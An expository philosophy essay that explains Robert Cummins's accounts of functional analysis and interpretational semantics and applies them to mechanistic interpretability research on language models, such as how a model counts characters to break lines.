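# Robert Cummins on functional analysis and representation, and what they offer for reading neural networks

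## What the question is and the terms it needs

Robert Cummins is an American philosopher who has written mainly about how psychologists explain what a mind can do, and what it is for a state of a mind or a computer to represent something. Cummins's examples are adding machines, chess programs and simple visual systems. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a trained network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Researchers in this field often say that part of a network represents something. Cummins's theory bears on what such a claim means and whether it can be true independently of any observer.

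### A network that counts characters

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and each of its layers computes new lists from the old ones. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each coded as an integer) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The multipliers in this arithmetic are set by a training procedure, not by hand. The procedure adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good, so how the trained network makes its predictions still has to be explained.

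In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, handles text whose lines break at a fixed width. One of their test passages has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line stops after the words "also called", 42 characters in. The obvious next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. That is too long to fit, and the model predicts a newline instead. A person would see that the word doesn't fit, but the model receives only a sequence of integers, without character counts.

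Gurnee and colleagues conclude that activations in the model's early layers represent the number of characters so far in the current line. Part of their evidence comes from a probe, a small separate classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They also found ten features (patterns of activity to which researchers give a meaning) that track the count. One is active when the count is between about 35 and 55, and another when it is between about 45 and 65. When they averaged the activations separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation.

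So far this shows only that the count is there to be found. To learn whether the model uses it they needed interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal state of a network and observes what changes in the output. The crudest kind is ablation, which deletes a component or sets it to zero. Ablating the space in which the curve lies had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. The finer kind substitutes one state for another. Write $\mu_c$ for the average activation over all tokens at which the count is $c$. Near the end of the "aluminum" passage Gurnee and colleagues replaced the actual activation $a$ by

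$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

which takes out the average for 42 characters and puts in the average for some other count. Varying $c$ changed whether the model broke the line, and a change confined to the six dimensions was enough to do it.

They also traced much of the circuit, the connected parts that perform the task. Features for the current count and for the line width jointly activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the planned next word to raise or lower the probability of a newline. It is unclear how typical this case is. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three other models, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest. They found such curves where the model can compute the quantity from the individual token, but higher-dimensional or incoherent arrangements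 where it has to combine several positions or extract a meaning.

### What could make the claim false

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still ask what the word "represents" adds to them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe someone who throws block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A successful probe may show no more than those instruments do. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they therefore set three conditions for representation. The first, and the only one a probe bears on, is that the activation pattern carries information about the thing. The pattern must also influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the model must be capable of misrepresenting the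 thing.

A network can appear to meet even that condition and still fail it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors language models use to encode the numbers from 0 to 999. In every system tested, these vectors vary periodically, with peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A table of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, although earlier researchers had taken them as a sign that a model has learned something about remainders, such as whether a number is even or what its last digit is. Fu and colleagues then trained probes to read a number's remainder on division by 10 from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It scored no better than chance on an LSTM, an older design, though the LSTM had learned from the same data and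 had the larger peak at period 10.

A toy construction from their proof shows how this can happen. Write each number as $n = r + 10m$, so that 37 has $r = 7$ and $m = 3$, and suppose that a single activation encodes it as $Ar + Bm$. The strength of the periodic signal depends only on $A$, while $B$ determines how widely numbers with the same last digit scatter. If $B$ is large enough, the ten groups interleave so much that no linear probe can sort them much better than chance. The peaks alone were therefore poor evidence that the LSTM represents last digits. Even the transformer's 85 satisfies only the first condition.

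The character count does better, since the ablation and the substitution bear directly on the second condition, and what Gurnee and colleagues call a visual illusion bears on the third. They inserted the string "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line. When the model counts, its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, normally draw on the previous newline. After the insertion, the heads also drew on the "@@", and the model failed to predict the newline. Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 other two-character strings. Most left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mostly bits of computer code, severely disrupted the prediction.

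Whether this is a miscount depends on what the state represents. "@@" is a marker in the files that programmers use to record changes to code, and in such a file it can be right to start counting from there. The state could therefore represent the number of characters since the last marker that starts a line, in which case the model got that number right. The substitution experiment does not distinguish between the two descriptions, because they agree in the original passage. Calling the case an error requires an independent account of what the state is for. Theories of mental representation have long had the same problem, and Cummins's 1996 book on the subject begins from it.

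People also want to rely on the answers to learn what a model knows, including what its output does not reveal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and ask how to learn what it knows when someone has tampered with the cameras but the picture looks fine. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes one proposal, which is to locate structure inside the model by searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in its output. On this approach, one interprets an internal state by its place in the best explanation of what the model does. Cummins developed a theory of meaning of this kind, for computers and minds, about three decades earlier.

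### Capacity, representation and content

A capacity is something a system can do under given conditions, such as adding two numbers or breaking lines in the right place. Cummins thinks capacities are what psychology has to explain. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use a similar term in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they describe their field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie networks' "capabilities".

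A representation is a state of a system that stands for something, and its content is what it stands for. When Paul Revere's associates hung two lanterns in a Boston church tower in 1775, the state was the pair of lit lanterns and the content was that British troops were setting out by water. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, uses the lanterns to argue that a thing can have a proposition as its content without belonging to anything like a language. Someone could also know every physical detail of the lanterns without knowing their content.

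Philosophers often call the state that carries a content the vehicle of that content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the space of activations and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher can be right about the content and still be wrong about the vehicle. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku lays out the character count along a curve in several dimensions. Someone who took the linear probe's R² of 0.985 at face value would correctly conclude that the model represents the count, but would think the count was laid out along a single straight line.

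A system can also have information without having a vehicle for it. Cummins's example is a word processor's search routine, which tries to match a character against the second letter of the search term only if the previous character matched the first. When the routine is at that step, one can infer that the first letter matched, but no data structure in the program records this. The program works correctly without such a record, so correct behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system represents what the behaviour depends on. Representing something is also not enough for believing it. A program that parses sentences builds representations of their grammar, and these are not even plausible candidates for beliefs, so finding out what a network represents does not settle what it knows.

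The account of content closest in spirit to a probing experiment is covariance, on which a state represents what it varies with. For example, researchers call a structure in a frog's visual cortex a motion detector because its activity rises and falls with motion in the frog's field of view. Cummins relates a problem for this account from the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A bee's dance represents flowers in a certain direction even though the flowers are often missing, and it varies just as reliably with things it does not represent, such as the absence of an insecticide cloud there.

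Cummins advises against asking what representation is in general, since different sciences may well use different notions of it. He proposes taking a particular theory, finding out how its explanations use representation, and then asking what representation would have to be for those explanations to be true. His model is the question in the philosophy of physics of what space must be like if general relativity is true. In the line-breaking case, the question becomes what the claim that a curve represents a count adds to the explanation. We can describe how certain attention heads rotate one curve against another, followed by a newline, without making that claim. The claim lets us also see the rotation as a comparison of the characters used with the characters allowed, and the newline as the right result.

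### Cummins's three works

Cummins developed the theory in stages. "Functional Analysis" (1975) is about explanation and has little to do with meaning. It holds that one explains a capacity by showing that it consists in the organised exercise of simpler capacities. *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989) adds an account of content, on which a state means whatever an interpretation assigns to it, when that interpretation shows the system to be computing some function. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) separates a representation's content from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion, and explains error as a mismatch between the two.

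Cummins's views do not form a single doctrine. Williams and colleagues class his 1996 book with theories that base content on a structural correspondence between internal activity and something outside, whereas his 1989 book gives content a different basis. Whether his views fit neural networks may depend on which of his works one has in mind.

### Two questions

Is mechanistic interpretability functional analysis in Cummins's 1975 sense? The work of Gurnee and colleagues resembles it, since they start from something the model can do and break it up into counting, comparing and deciding. But Millière and Buckner, like Williams and colleagues, describe the field as a search for mechanisms, the parts of a system whose causal interactions produce the behaviour. An analysis into simpler capacities could be correct even if no separate part of the network had any one of those capacities. The two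 kinds of explanation are therefore different, though in good cases one account may provide both.

The other question is whether the content that researchers assign is observer-relative, meaning that it holds only relative to someone's interests, conventions or interpretation. Two papers give some reason to suspect that it is, though less than it may seem. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count both as ten separate features and as one continuous curve, and regard these as views of the same object. Williams and colleagues note that a common method for finding features yields more or fewer of them depending on the experimenter's choices, and they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. But the ten features and the curve are two ways of describing the vehicle, and the content is a number of characters under both descriptions.

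Whether content depends on an interpreter matters a great deal for a theory of mind. Cummins insisted in 1996 that we must not define representation in terms of thinking or intending, because cognitive science uses representation to explain them. If states had content only because some thinker interpreted them, the explanation would be circular. This circularity is weaker for a neural network, because its interpreters are outside it. But if the network's states had content only through interpretation, a claim about what it represents would be partly a claim about its researchers, and it is hard to see how such a claim could reveal something they had all missed. The interpreter also need not be a person. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* envisages explanations that an algorithm would use, and that might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to humans. If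 an explanation that nobody can read can still determine what a state means, then depending on an observer cannot simply mean depending on a human reader.

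## Functional analysis: explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

Biologists say the function of the heart is to circulate blood, and the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to photosynthesise. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) asked what such statements explain, and criticised two assumptions that most philosophers writing on the subject had made. The first was that these statements explain why the heart or the chlorophyll is there, which Cummins thought was false. The second was that a part performs its function by contributing to some activity of a larger system that contains it, or by helping to keep that system in some condition. Cummins thought this left out what makes an effect a function.

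### Why the heart is there

Carl Hempel, one of the philosophers Cummins criticizes, took an explanation to be a deduction from general laws and particular facts. Suppose we try to explain in this way why an animal has a heart. The animal is working properly, it works properly only if its blood circulates, and if it had a heart, its blood would circulate. It doesn't follow that the animal has a heart, since something else might be circulating the blood. The deduction would be valid if we added the premise that blood circulates *only* if there is a heart, but that premise is false, because surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps.

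Hempel saw this problem. Ernest Nagel accepted the stronger assumption anyway. A defender of Nagel could restrict the assumption to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has intervened. Cummins replies that the function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but even in normal circumstances it isn't necessary for that, because the right kidney could do the job alone.

Even a valid deduction of the heart's presence from its function would not explain why the heart is there, because what a heart does is not among the causes of its presence. Similarly, we can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. An artefact's function can explain its presence, but only in the sense that someone put it there for that purpose, as with the upright part of a sundial, which is there to cast a shadow. If a stone had fallen from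 a ruin into the right spot, local people might have told the time by it for centuries, but its function would not explain why it was there.

Cummins thinks that a part's function helps explain something the whole can do, and that philosophers were wrong to use it to explain why the part is there. For example, we can infer that a plant contains chlorophyll from the fact that it photosynthesises, but we can do this because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis.

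The obvious objection is that hearts exist because they pumped blood in our ancestors, who survived as a result. Cummins denies even this. He argues that mutation changes an organism's genetic plan without regard to what the resulting structure will do, and that natural selection can only eliminate plans. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, accepts Cummins's view of what functional analysis explains but thinks this argument is mistaken. A particular heart's pumping cannot have caused that heart to exist, but pumping by earlier hearts helped to keep hearts in the population, so it is part of the reason later ones exist. McClamrock seems to be right about this, but the point does little damage to Cummins's account, because we can explain the presence of hearts by their history and still explain circulation by what hearts do.

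The assumption about contributions has a different fault. The heart has many effects, including the sounds it makes, so we need a way to tell which of them are functions. Hempel picked those that contribute to the organism's proper working order. But being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, so this definition is circular. If we count contributions to any condition at all, every effect becomes a function. The heart would have the function of keeping the circulatory system from being quiet, and the appendix would have the function of keeping people vulnerable to appendicitis. If we name one particular condition, such as the survival of the species, we get some cases wrong. Cummins thinks that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings have the function of enabling them to fly, and we would still want to know how they do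 it.

### Subsumption and analysis

Cummins's own account starts from dispositions. Salt is soluble, for example, which means that it would dissolve if put in water. Not everything dissolves in water, so some fact about salt must explain why it does. He distinguishes two strategies for explaining a disposition.

One is subsumption, which means showing that the behaviour is an instance of laws that hold for everything. Take the disposition to rise in water of one's own accord. Suppose that an object has mass $m$ and volume $V$, and that $m/V$ is less than the density of water, $\rho$. By Archimedes' principle the water pushes the object up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. When we let go of the object under water, the net upward force on it is therefore

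$$f = \rho V g - m g = (\rho V - m)\,g > 0,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and so the object rises. Corks and balloons obey the same laws as everything else here. The only special fact about them is their low density.

The other strategy is analysis. One breaks down a disposition $d$ of an object into other dispositions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of the object or its components, and shows that their "programmed" manifestation results in or amounts to a manifestation of $d$. By "programmed" Cummins means only that one could specify the organisation in a program or flow chart, whether or not anyone has written one. We tend to speak of capacities instead of dispositions when we use this strategy.

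An assembly line is the simplest example. It can produce a car because each worker or machine can do one limited task, and doing those tasks in a certain order results in a car. A circuit diagram explains a device's capacity in the same way. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain electrical capacity, and the lines between the symbols show how to connect the objects. Someone who understands the diagram can see how the device works without knowing what its parts are made of.

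Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities can be combined with explaining it by general laws. Biologists explain what an organism can do by the capacities of its circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, and explain those in turn by the capacities of organs. Ideally they continue until they reach capacities so simple that general laws account for them. Psychologists also analyse capacities. The behaviourist John Watson, for example, tried to explain how an animal runs a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the previous response or by something the animal meets as a result of it. Cummins thinks that Watson's analysis was of limited value, but that psychologists were right to keep looking for analyses.

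### The definition

We can now say what a function is. Let $A$ be an analysis that explains how a system $s$ is able to $\psi$. Relative to $A$, a thing $x$ functions as a $\phi$ in $s$ exactly when

1. $x$ is capable of $\phi$-ing in $s$, and
2. $A$ accounts appropriately and adequately for $s$'s capacity to $\psi$, and does so partly by appeal to $x$'s capacity to $\phi$ in $s$.

In the standard example, $s$ is the circulatory system, $\psi$-ing is transporting food, oxygen and wastes, $x$ is the heart, and $\phi$-ing is pumping.

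The capability clause requires that the heart be able to pump where it is, in that circulatory system. This is not enough for it to function as a pump. Its ability to pump must also help explain what the larger system can do. Much depends on the words "appropriately and adequately", which Cummins doesn't define. An account that is false of the system presumably isn't adequate. Whether an account is appropriate depends on how much there is for an analysis to explain.

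The definition also makes every function relative to an analysis. Suppose an assembly line makes two products, and one worker's skill at welding matters to only one of them. Welding is then that worker's function relative to the analysis of how the line makes that product, but not relative to the analysis of how it makes the other. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because everyone has the usual analysis in mind. We choose which capacity to explain, but it is a matter of fact whether the heart can pump and whether its pumping explains the transport of oxygen.

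This relativity lets Cummins avoid the circularity in Hempel's account. The containing system must have a capacity but need not have a function, so we can analyse what a whole organism does without saying what it is for.

Sometimes the simpler capacities belong to the whole system rather than to separate parts. A person who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, if no instruction requires special skill. We say that stirring has a function, such as keeping the mixture from sticking to the pot, not that stirring is the function of the cook. In another recipe, stirring may have a different function. Cummins therefore adds a second version of the definition, in which an activity of the whole system replaces the part $x$.

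### When an analysis is worth giving

Heart sounds again pose a problem. Each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and together these noises make up the characteristic throb of a mammal's circulation. The system can produce this throb at various tempos because the heart can beat at various rates. All of this is true, and it has the form of an analysis. So is the heart's function to make a throbbing noise?

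Cummins answers that the explanatory interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to how much less sophisticated the simpler capacities are than the one being explained, how different they are from it in type, and how complex their organisation is. These tend to go together, because simpler capacities that are very unlike the original need a lot of organisation to produce it. He gives the example of a computer. Storing ones and zeros is nothing like solving a problem in logic, so we learn a great deal from an account of how a machine does the second by doing the first.

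The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all three measures. It explains a noise by other noises, the heart's ability to vary its tempo is hardly simpler than the whole system's, and the sounds are organised only in that they occur together. We could explain the throb about as well by subsumption, so we gain nothing by talking of functions. But all three measures are matters of degree, and Cummins accepts that there is no sharp line between cases where talk of functions is appropriate and cases where it isn't, which he calls "philosophically disappointing".

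The more an explanation depends on a system's organisation, the less it depends on physical details. That is why a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, whereas a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in different ways. This is also why a high score doesn't make an analysis true. Someone could invent an intricate flow chart that builds chess playing out of very simple steps, yet it might not describe how any real player plays.

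### Too many functions

Critics have mostly objected that the definition is too broad. Mark Couch collects several of their examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*. In one, from Paul Griffiths, a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. It contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, but it seems odd to say that the dirt has a function. Ruth Millikan similarly objected that the definition does not distinguish the heart's pumping from the noise it makes.

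The three measures work quite well for the dirt example. Blocking liquid is not much simpler than controlling its flow, or very different from it, so there is little to analyse. The measures work less well for another of Millikan's examples, in which rain clouds have the function of watering crops. Growing is far more sophisticated than releasing water, it is different in type, and the organisation that connects them is complex. The clouds therefore seem to pass on all three measures if we can count the weather and the field as one system.

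According to Couch's article, Cummins replies that researchers' interests decide which effects count, so no function is genuine in an absolute sense. Cummins is more guarded in the 1975 paper. He allows that the heart may function as a noise-maker relative to *some* analysis, for instance if its thumping helped to explain a psychological disposition. But he denies that the trivial analysis of circulatory noise supports that claim, and says he cannot take seriously the idea that all such distinctions are arbitrary.

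McClamrock would add that a structure has a function only if performing that function in the past helped cause its present ability to perform it. Past flight helped shape the wings of today's pigeons, so flight remains a function of their wings even if it no longer helps the species survive. This requirement rules out the dirt, which got stuck by accident, and the clouds, since watering crops did nothing to make clouds able to rain.

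Cummins gives an apparent counterexample. Worshippers use a hollow in a large stone to hold holy water, although a glacier made the hollow. McClamrock replies that the glacier explains the hollow's shape, but the hollow's usefulness explains why it has a place in the ritual. This is plausible, though it shifts the question from why the hollow exists to why people use it. McClamrock also notes that, through learning or training, a structure's effects can shape the structure itself within an individual's lifetime. A trained neural network seems to be an example, since training adjusts the network's multipliers according to their effect on its predictions.

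The extra requirement is needed if "function" has to mean what a thing is *for*. But if the aim is to explain how a field of wheat grows, mentioning the rain does no harm, and the history of the clouds adds nothing. Counting too many things as functions is therefore a serious fault in a definition of purpose but a fairly minor one in an account of how things work.

### Malfunction

A diseased heart that cannot pump is a harder case, because the capability clause implies that it doesn't have the function of pumping. But we want to say that pumping is its function and that it is failing to perform it. Karen Neander argued that biologists routinely classify malformed organs by functions they cannot perform, and therefore need a different notion of function. On Neander's account, the function of a heart is whatever natural selection favoured hearts for doing in the past, so a heart can have that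 function however badly it works. McClamrock's requirement doesn't solve this problem, because it still refers to what the structure can do.

Cummins accepts the consequence. In a footnote he allows that we may say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't, but he takes this to describe what its designers intended. He sets such remarks aside because brains and organisms have no designers, and because the designers of complex computers may be wrong about what their machines do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two similar replies. Paul Davies holds that a heart that cannot pump is simply nonfunctional, and that we call it defective because similar-looking hearts have led us to expect it to pump. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart by its structure and ancestry, without mentioning any function.

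According to a more recent defence, Cummins's definition does not exclude malfunction. "Capable of pumping" is incomplete until we say under what conditions. Imagine two rockets of identical design, one with a full tank and the other with an empty one. The empty rocket is capable of launching if we count filling the tank as part of launching it, but not if all we do is press the button.

To make this precise, we can list for each capacity the conditions $T$ that trigger it and the conditions $B$ that a thing must already satisfy in order to have it. Two capacities belong to the same family when they have the same result and

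$$T_1 \cup B_1 = T_2 \cup B_2.$$

Fuel is in $B$ for the full rocket but moves to $T$ for the empty one. Something is dysfunctional if it has a capacity in the right family, but that capacity needs more triggering conditions than some reference capacity does. A failing heart can still pump well enough if medication restores the ratio of its strength to the blood pressure. Because circulation depends on the heart, the circulatory system then needs the medication too. The same analysis explains both the healthy animal and the sick one, which is an advantage over saying that the sick heart has no function.

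Cummins's definition can accommodate malfunction, but it doesn't specify what is normal. Something outside the definition has to set the reference capacity, which might be what most hearts can do, what evolution selected or what a designer intended. If we can choose the conditions freely enough, almost anything could count as dysfunctional. So an analysis of the line-breaking model's attention heads cannot by itself establish whether the model miscounted after the string "@@".

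### Analysing a capacity and analysing a system

In the 1975 examples, each simpler capacity usually belongs to a part, such as a worker, a resistor or the heart. The cook is an exception, and such exceptions became more important in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (Cummins, 1983) and *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (Cummins, 2000). The 2000 essay gives the example of multiplying 27 by 32. In the method children learn at school, one multiplies 27 by 2 to get 54 and by 3 to get 81, moves the 81 one place to the left, and adds to get 864. This requires multiplying 2 by 7, and adding 5 and 1 in the tens column. These are simpler capacities, and exercising them in an organised way amounts to multiplying 27 by 32. But they are capacities of the whole person, and as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain has the job of adding 5 and 1.

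In *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, Atkinson (1998) calls the two kinds of analysis "capacity analysis" and "componential analysis". A capacity analysis divides a task of the whole system into smaller tasks of the whole system, as a recipe does. A componential analysis explains what the system can do by what its components do. Atkinson reserves the term "functional analysis" for the kind of componential analysis that psychologists draw as boxes and arrows, whereas Cummins uses it for the analysis of the capacity itself. In Cummins's sense, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and a textbook on long division could both contain functional analyses, even if only the former described a system's parts.

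According to Cummins, the analysis of a capacity tells us little, if anything, about the parts of the system that has it. He wrote in his 1983 book, in a passage quoted by Atkinson, that the analysis of multiplication seems to put no constraints at all on an analysis into components. By 2000 he had softened this to "very indirect constraints". The change is small but sensible, since the components, whatever they are, must together be able to carry out the steps. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, goes further in defending such analyses, arguing that they can be good explanations without mentioning components.

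Cummins thought that explaining a capacity also requires looking at the physical system that has it. In 1983, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called analysis "only the first step" and instantiation the second, meaning that a complete theory must show in detail how the system realises the capacity. In his 2000 essay, he argues that unless an analysis ends in simple dispositions that we can explain by looking at the system, we have no reason to think that we have analysed the capacity as that system has it. We may only have found one way to do the task.

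On Hempel's account, psychologists would explain behaviour by deducing it from the laws they discover. But Cummins observes that psychologists usually call such laws "effects", and that an effect is something that needs explaining. The McGurk effect, for instance, is that people tend to hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Stating this effect doesn't explain why anyone hears that consonant. A law can also make good predictions without explaining anything. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them.

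Effects can also be evidence of how a system works. Two machines might both multiply, one by the school method and the other by repeated addition. Both give the same answers, so we can't use those to tell which is which. But the adding machine takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the other machine's time depends on how many digits the multiplier has. These delays are good evidence of each machine's method, though nobody would build a theory of multiplication to explain them. Cummins adds that the evidence could mislead us, because a third machine could use the school method, compute how long the adding machine would have taken, and delay its answer to match. To expose it, we might have to disable the timer without disabling the multiplier, or try numbers so large that the timing calculation itself causes a delay.

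Even specifying the capacity can be hard. No single function from board positions to moves constitutes playing intelligent chess, because good players make different moves in the same position, and the same player may do so on different days. Cummins concludes that in practice the only way to specify such a function is to write a procedure that computes it. The description of the capacity then already contains one explanation of it, which makes it hard to compare that explanation fairly with others.

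The essay also briefly compares ordinary programming with training a neural network. To write an ordinary program for a task, a programmer must first know a way to do it. Training a network requires only a representative set of inputs paired with correct responses, so people can build a system that does something nobody knows how to do. The downside, Cummins notes, is that they may still have little idea how the trained network does the task. But he thought studying a network would be much easier than studying a living brain.

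## Interpretational semantics: meaning as part of explaining what a system computes

A functional analysis of an adding machine can explain how pressing certain buttons leads to a certain display, but not why that amounts to adding. Addition relates numbers, and numbers are not physical, so no machine can literally take in two numbers and give out a third. *Interpretational Semantics*, the eighth chapter of Cummins's *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), begins with this puzzle. The obvious answer is that the machine handles numerals, which are physical and represent numbers. Cummins's theory is an account of what "represent" means in that answer.

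### Satisfying one function and instantiating another

The user of a simple adding machine presses clear, the first number, plus, the second number and equals, and then reads the display. Let $g$ be the function that takes each such sequence of button presses to the resulting display. The machine *satisfies* $g$, because the arguments and values of $g$ are states of the machine or events in it. It can't satisfy addition, because the arguments and values of addition are numbers. Cummins says that it *instantiates* addition, meaning that it satisfies a function that we can interpret as addition. When someone presses the buttons that we interpret as $n$ and $m$, the machine normally shows the display that we interpret as $n+m$.

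His diagram of this is named after London's Tower Bridge, which has two towers joined by a roadway near the water and a walkway high above it. The roadway is $g$, which runs from button presses to display. The walkway is addition, which runs from a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation. One leads up from the buttons to the numbers they represent, and the other leads up from the display to the number it represents. We can get from the buttons to a number at the top of the far tower either by running the machine and interpreting its display, or by interpreting the buttons and adding the numbers ourselves. If the machine adds, both routes end at the same number.

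In symbols, there must be an interpretation $I$ such that, for every button sequence $x$ and display $y$,

$$g(x) = y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad +(I(x)) = I(y).$$

This requires, from left to right, that the machine's display stand for the correct sum and, from right to left, that no other display stand for that sum. Cummins describes $g$ and addition as isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one mapping takes one to the other and preserves the relation between arguments and values.

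A device with three states is small enough to check completely. Suppose it has three buttons and three lights, with each set labelled $a$, $b$ and $c$. Pressing two buttons, in either order, turns on one light. Let the interpretation be $I(a)=0$, $I(b)=1$ and $I(c)=2$.

| What the device does | The same line under the interpretation |
|---|---|
| $a \cdot a = a$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| $a \cdot b = b$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ |
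| $a \cdot c = c$ | $0 + 2 = 2$ |
| $b \cdot b = c$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| $b \cdot c = a$ | $1 + 2 = 0$ |
| $c \cdot c = b$ | $2 + 2 = 1$ |

The left-hand column specifies $g$ completely, without using numbers. The right-hand column is addition modulo 3, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. For example, 1 and 2 make 3, which leaves 0, and 2 and 2 make 4, which leaves 1. Every line is correct, so the device instantiates addition modulo 3. The match is complete because addition modulo 3 involves only three numbers, whereas an ordinary adding machine meets the condition only for numbers that fit on its display.

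### Where functional analysis comes in

Given the interpretation, we can explain how the device adds by explaining how it satisfies $g$. It may do this by computing $g$, and Cummins says that to compute $g$ is to execute a program that gives output $o$ for input $i$ exactly when $g(i)=o$. But a device can also satisfy a function without computing anything, as a mousetrap does with the function from trippings to snappings. Similarly, the planets stay in their orbits without computing them, though a missile may compute its trajectory.

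Executing a program, in turn, is just satisfying the functions that make up its steps. Cummins thinks nothing else is needed to put the steps in the right order, because if the value of one step is an argument of another, the first step will cause the second. The system executes the program if a flow chart of the program, with its arrows read as causes, describes the system's causal structure.

This is the functional analysis of 1975 applied to $g$. Suppose that the three-state device contains a wheel with three positions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the wheel always starts at $a$. Button $a$ leaves the wheel where it is, button $b$ moves it on one place, and button $c$ moves it on two. The light shows where the wheel ends up. If we press $b$ and then $c$, the wheel moves one place and then two more, which brings it back to $a$. This explains the device's capacity to get from $b$ and $c$ to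 $a$ by two simpler capacities, exercised in turn. A second device might have the same table but a separate wire for each pair of buttons, and then there would be little to analyse. Both devices would instantiate addition modulo 3.

The account of the wheel doesn't mention numbers either. Functional analysis explains how the device satisfies $g$, and the interpretation shows that satisfying $g$ is a way of adding, so we need both to explain how the device adds. Cummins asks us to imagine an archaeologist who digs up an adding machine and knows from documents what it is. The archaeologist can turn the handle and watch the parts move, but this is more or less random manipulation until they find an interpretation under which the movements are calculations of sums.

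Cummins compares an interpretation to a pair of glasses that show only what matters to a certain problem. Through Newtonian glasses, a pool table looks like a set of arrows on a plane. Each arrow starts at a ball's centre of gravity, and its length and direction represent the ball's momentum. The glasses hide everything else about the balls, such as their colour, which makes it easier to see that the collisions conserve momentum. Similarly, an interpretation of an adding machine leaves out everything about the physical process except what we need in order to see it as addition.

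### No further fact

According to Cummins, the device's lights represent numbers without any "further fact" beyond the fact that $g$ instantiates the function. "Representation" is just a name for the relation that the interpretation sets up between the elements of $g$ and the numbers. Cummins thinks it more important that an adding machine represents numbers because it adds, though he agrees that there is a sense in which it adds because it represents numbers.

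Familiar numerals tend to hide this, because we read a displayed "5" as five whatever the machine is doing. Suppose someone relabels the three-state device, putting "1" on the button and light for $a$, and "0" on those for $b$. Pressing "1" twice now turns on the light labelled "1", and $1+1=1$ is false in arithmetic modulo 3. We would conclude that the labels are wrong, not that the device has stopped adding, and we would look for the right labels by finding a mapping that meets the condition. Cummins points out that calling a button mislabelled makes sense only if the button has a meaning in the system that doesn't depend on its label.

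Someone might reply that the labels are wrong only because they conflict with what the designer meant the buttons to stand for. But Cummins thinks that intending to represent something is one thing and succeeding is another. His example is a proof by Galileo about two moving bodies. One body starts from rest and accelerates uniformly for a time $t$, reaching a speed $v$. The other moves for the same time at a constant speed of $v/2$. Galileo proved that they travel the same distance. He drew a right-angled triangle with height $t$ and base $v$, and a rectangle with the same height and base $v/2$. The areas stand for the distances, and they are equal:

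$$\tfrac12 \cdot v \cdot t = \tfrac{v}{2} \cdot t.$$

The lines in this drawing represent times and speeds, and nothing in it represents the path of either body, so resemblance can't explain why the figures represent what they do. Galileo's intentions can't explain it either, because he could have had the same intentions and drawn figures whose areas didn't match the distances. According to Cummins, the figures represent what they do because the laws of geometry relate the areas to each other in the same way that the laws of mechanics relate the distances. The Tower Bridge picture fits this case too, with one span running from the area of the rectangle to the area of the triangle, and the other from the distance one body travels to the distance the other travels.

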